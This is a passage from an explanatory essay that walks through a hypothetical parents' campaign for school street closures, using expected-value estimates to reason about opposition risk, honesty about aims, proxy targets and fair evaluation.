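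An organisation can set a less demanding public standard without hiding its reasons. If one person in a hundred would give half their income when asked, and one in ten would give a tenth, the smaller request raises twice as much, assuming equal incomes. A charity can say that it chose the smaller request for that reason.

### One case from start to finish

In a hypothetical city with 40 schools, a group of parents wants cleaner air outside the school gates. Five schools already close their streets to cars at the start and end of the day, and the group estimates that each closure cuts pollution by 10 units a year. Drivers and shopkeepers grumble but haven't organised. The group thinks that if they did, the council would cancel every closure, including the first five.

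| New closures | Gain if nobody organises | Chance that opponents organise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 5% | 45 |
| 10 | 100 | 15% | 77.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 50% | 75 |
| 35 | 350 | 80% | 30 |

Permits for residents and deliveries would lower the chance of opposition by ten percentage points, to 5 per cent for ten closures and 40 per cent for twenty. The expected gains would then be 92.5 and 100. These figures are close and the chances are guesses, so the group asks for ten closures with permits. It can add more closures later.

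The group scores the remaining 35 schools by how much a closure should help, then draws ten by lottery from the top twenty. The lottery protects the group against errors in the scores, much as a quantiliser would. It also leaves ten similar schools for comparison.

Meanwhile, the group looks for a change that nobody opposes. Buses wait outside the 40 schools with their engines running, and stopping this would cut pollution by 2 units at each school. The bus company agrees because it will save fuel. The total cut of 80 units is nearly as much as ten closures would achieve, but closing the other 35 streets would cut 350, so the group keeps working on the contested closures.

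It expects traffic on nearby streets to get worse for two terms, until more families start walking. The next council election is two years away, so it asks for the closures to begin in September to leave time for the results to show. It also promises to ask the council to reopen the streets if nearby traffic is still more than 5 per cent above its old level after two terms.

Some members want to present the ten closures as the whole plan, because talk of 40 would alarm drivers. But thirty people know that the group hopes to include every school. If each has a 3 per cent chance of leaking this, the chance that it comes out is 60 per cent. A leak would confirm drivers' suspicions. So the group announces its full aim and says that the council will vote again once the results are in. It keeps only the dates of its air measurements secret, so that nobody can clear a street just for the test.

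Then a councillor notices how proudly the group counts its closures. He offers to support two more if it stays quiet about a car park he wants to build beside another school. The closures would remove 20 units of pollution and the car park would add 30. The group realises that it has begun to treat the number of closures as its goal. It publicly replaces its closure target with a target for air pollution outside all the schools, and turns him down. An offer of closures alone no longer tempts the group, and it stops counting a school as a success if the school puts up a sign but lets the cars through.

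After two terms, pollution has fallen by 11 units at the ten newly closed streets and by 3 at the comparison schools. The group leaves out two comparison schools next to closed streets, where diverted traffic would have made the closures look better than they were. So the closures account for about 8 units of the fall at each street, a little less than the group hoped. Nearby traffic is 4 per cent above its old level, so the streets stay closed.

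But shopkeepers have formed an association, which says it exists because of the closures, though most of its complaints are about late deliveries on three streets. If the group asks for ten more closures now, it estimates a 30 per cent chance that the association will get every closure cancelled. Success would gain the group 80 and losing the existing closures would set it back about 130, so the expected gain is only 17. The group thinks that persuading the council to change the delivery hours first would cut the risk to 10 per cent and raise the expected gain to 59. It therefore spends the next term on deliveries and plans to ask for the ten closures after that.
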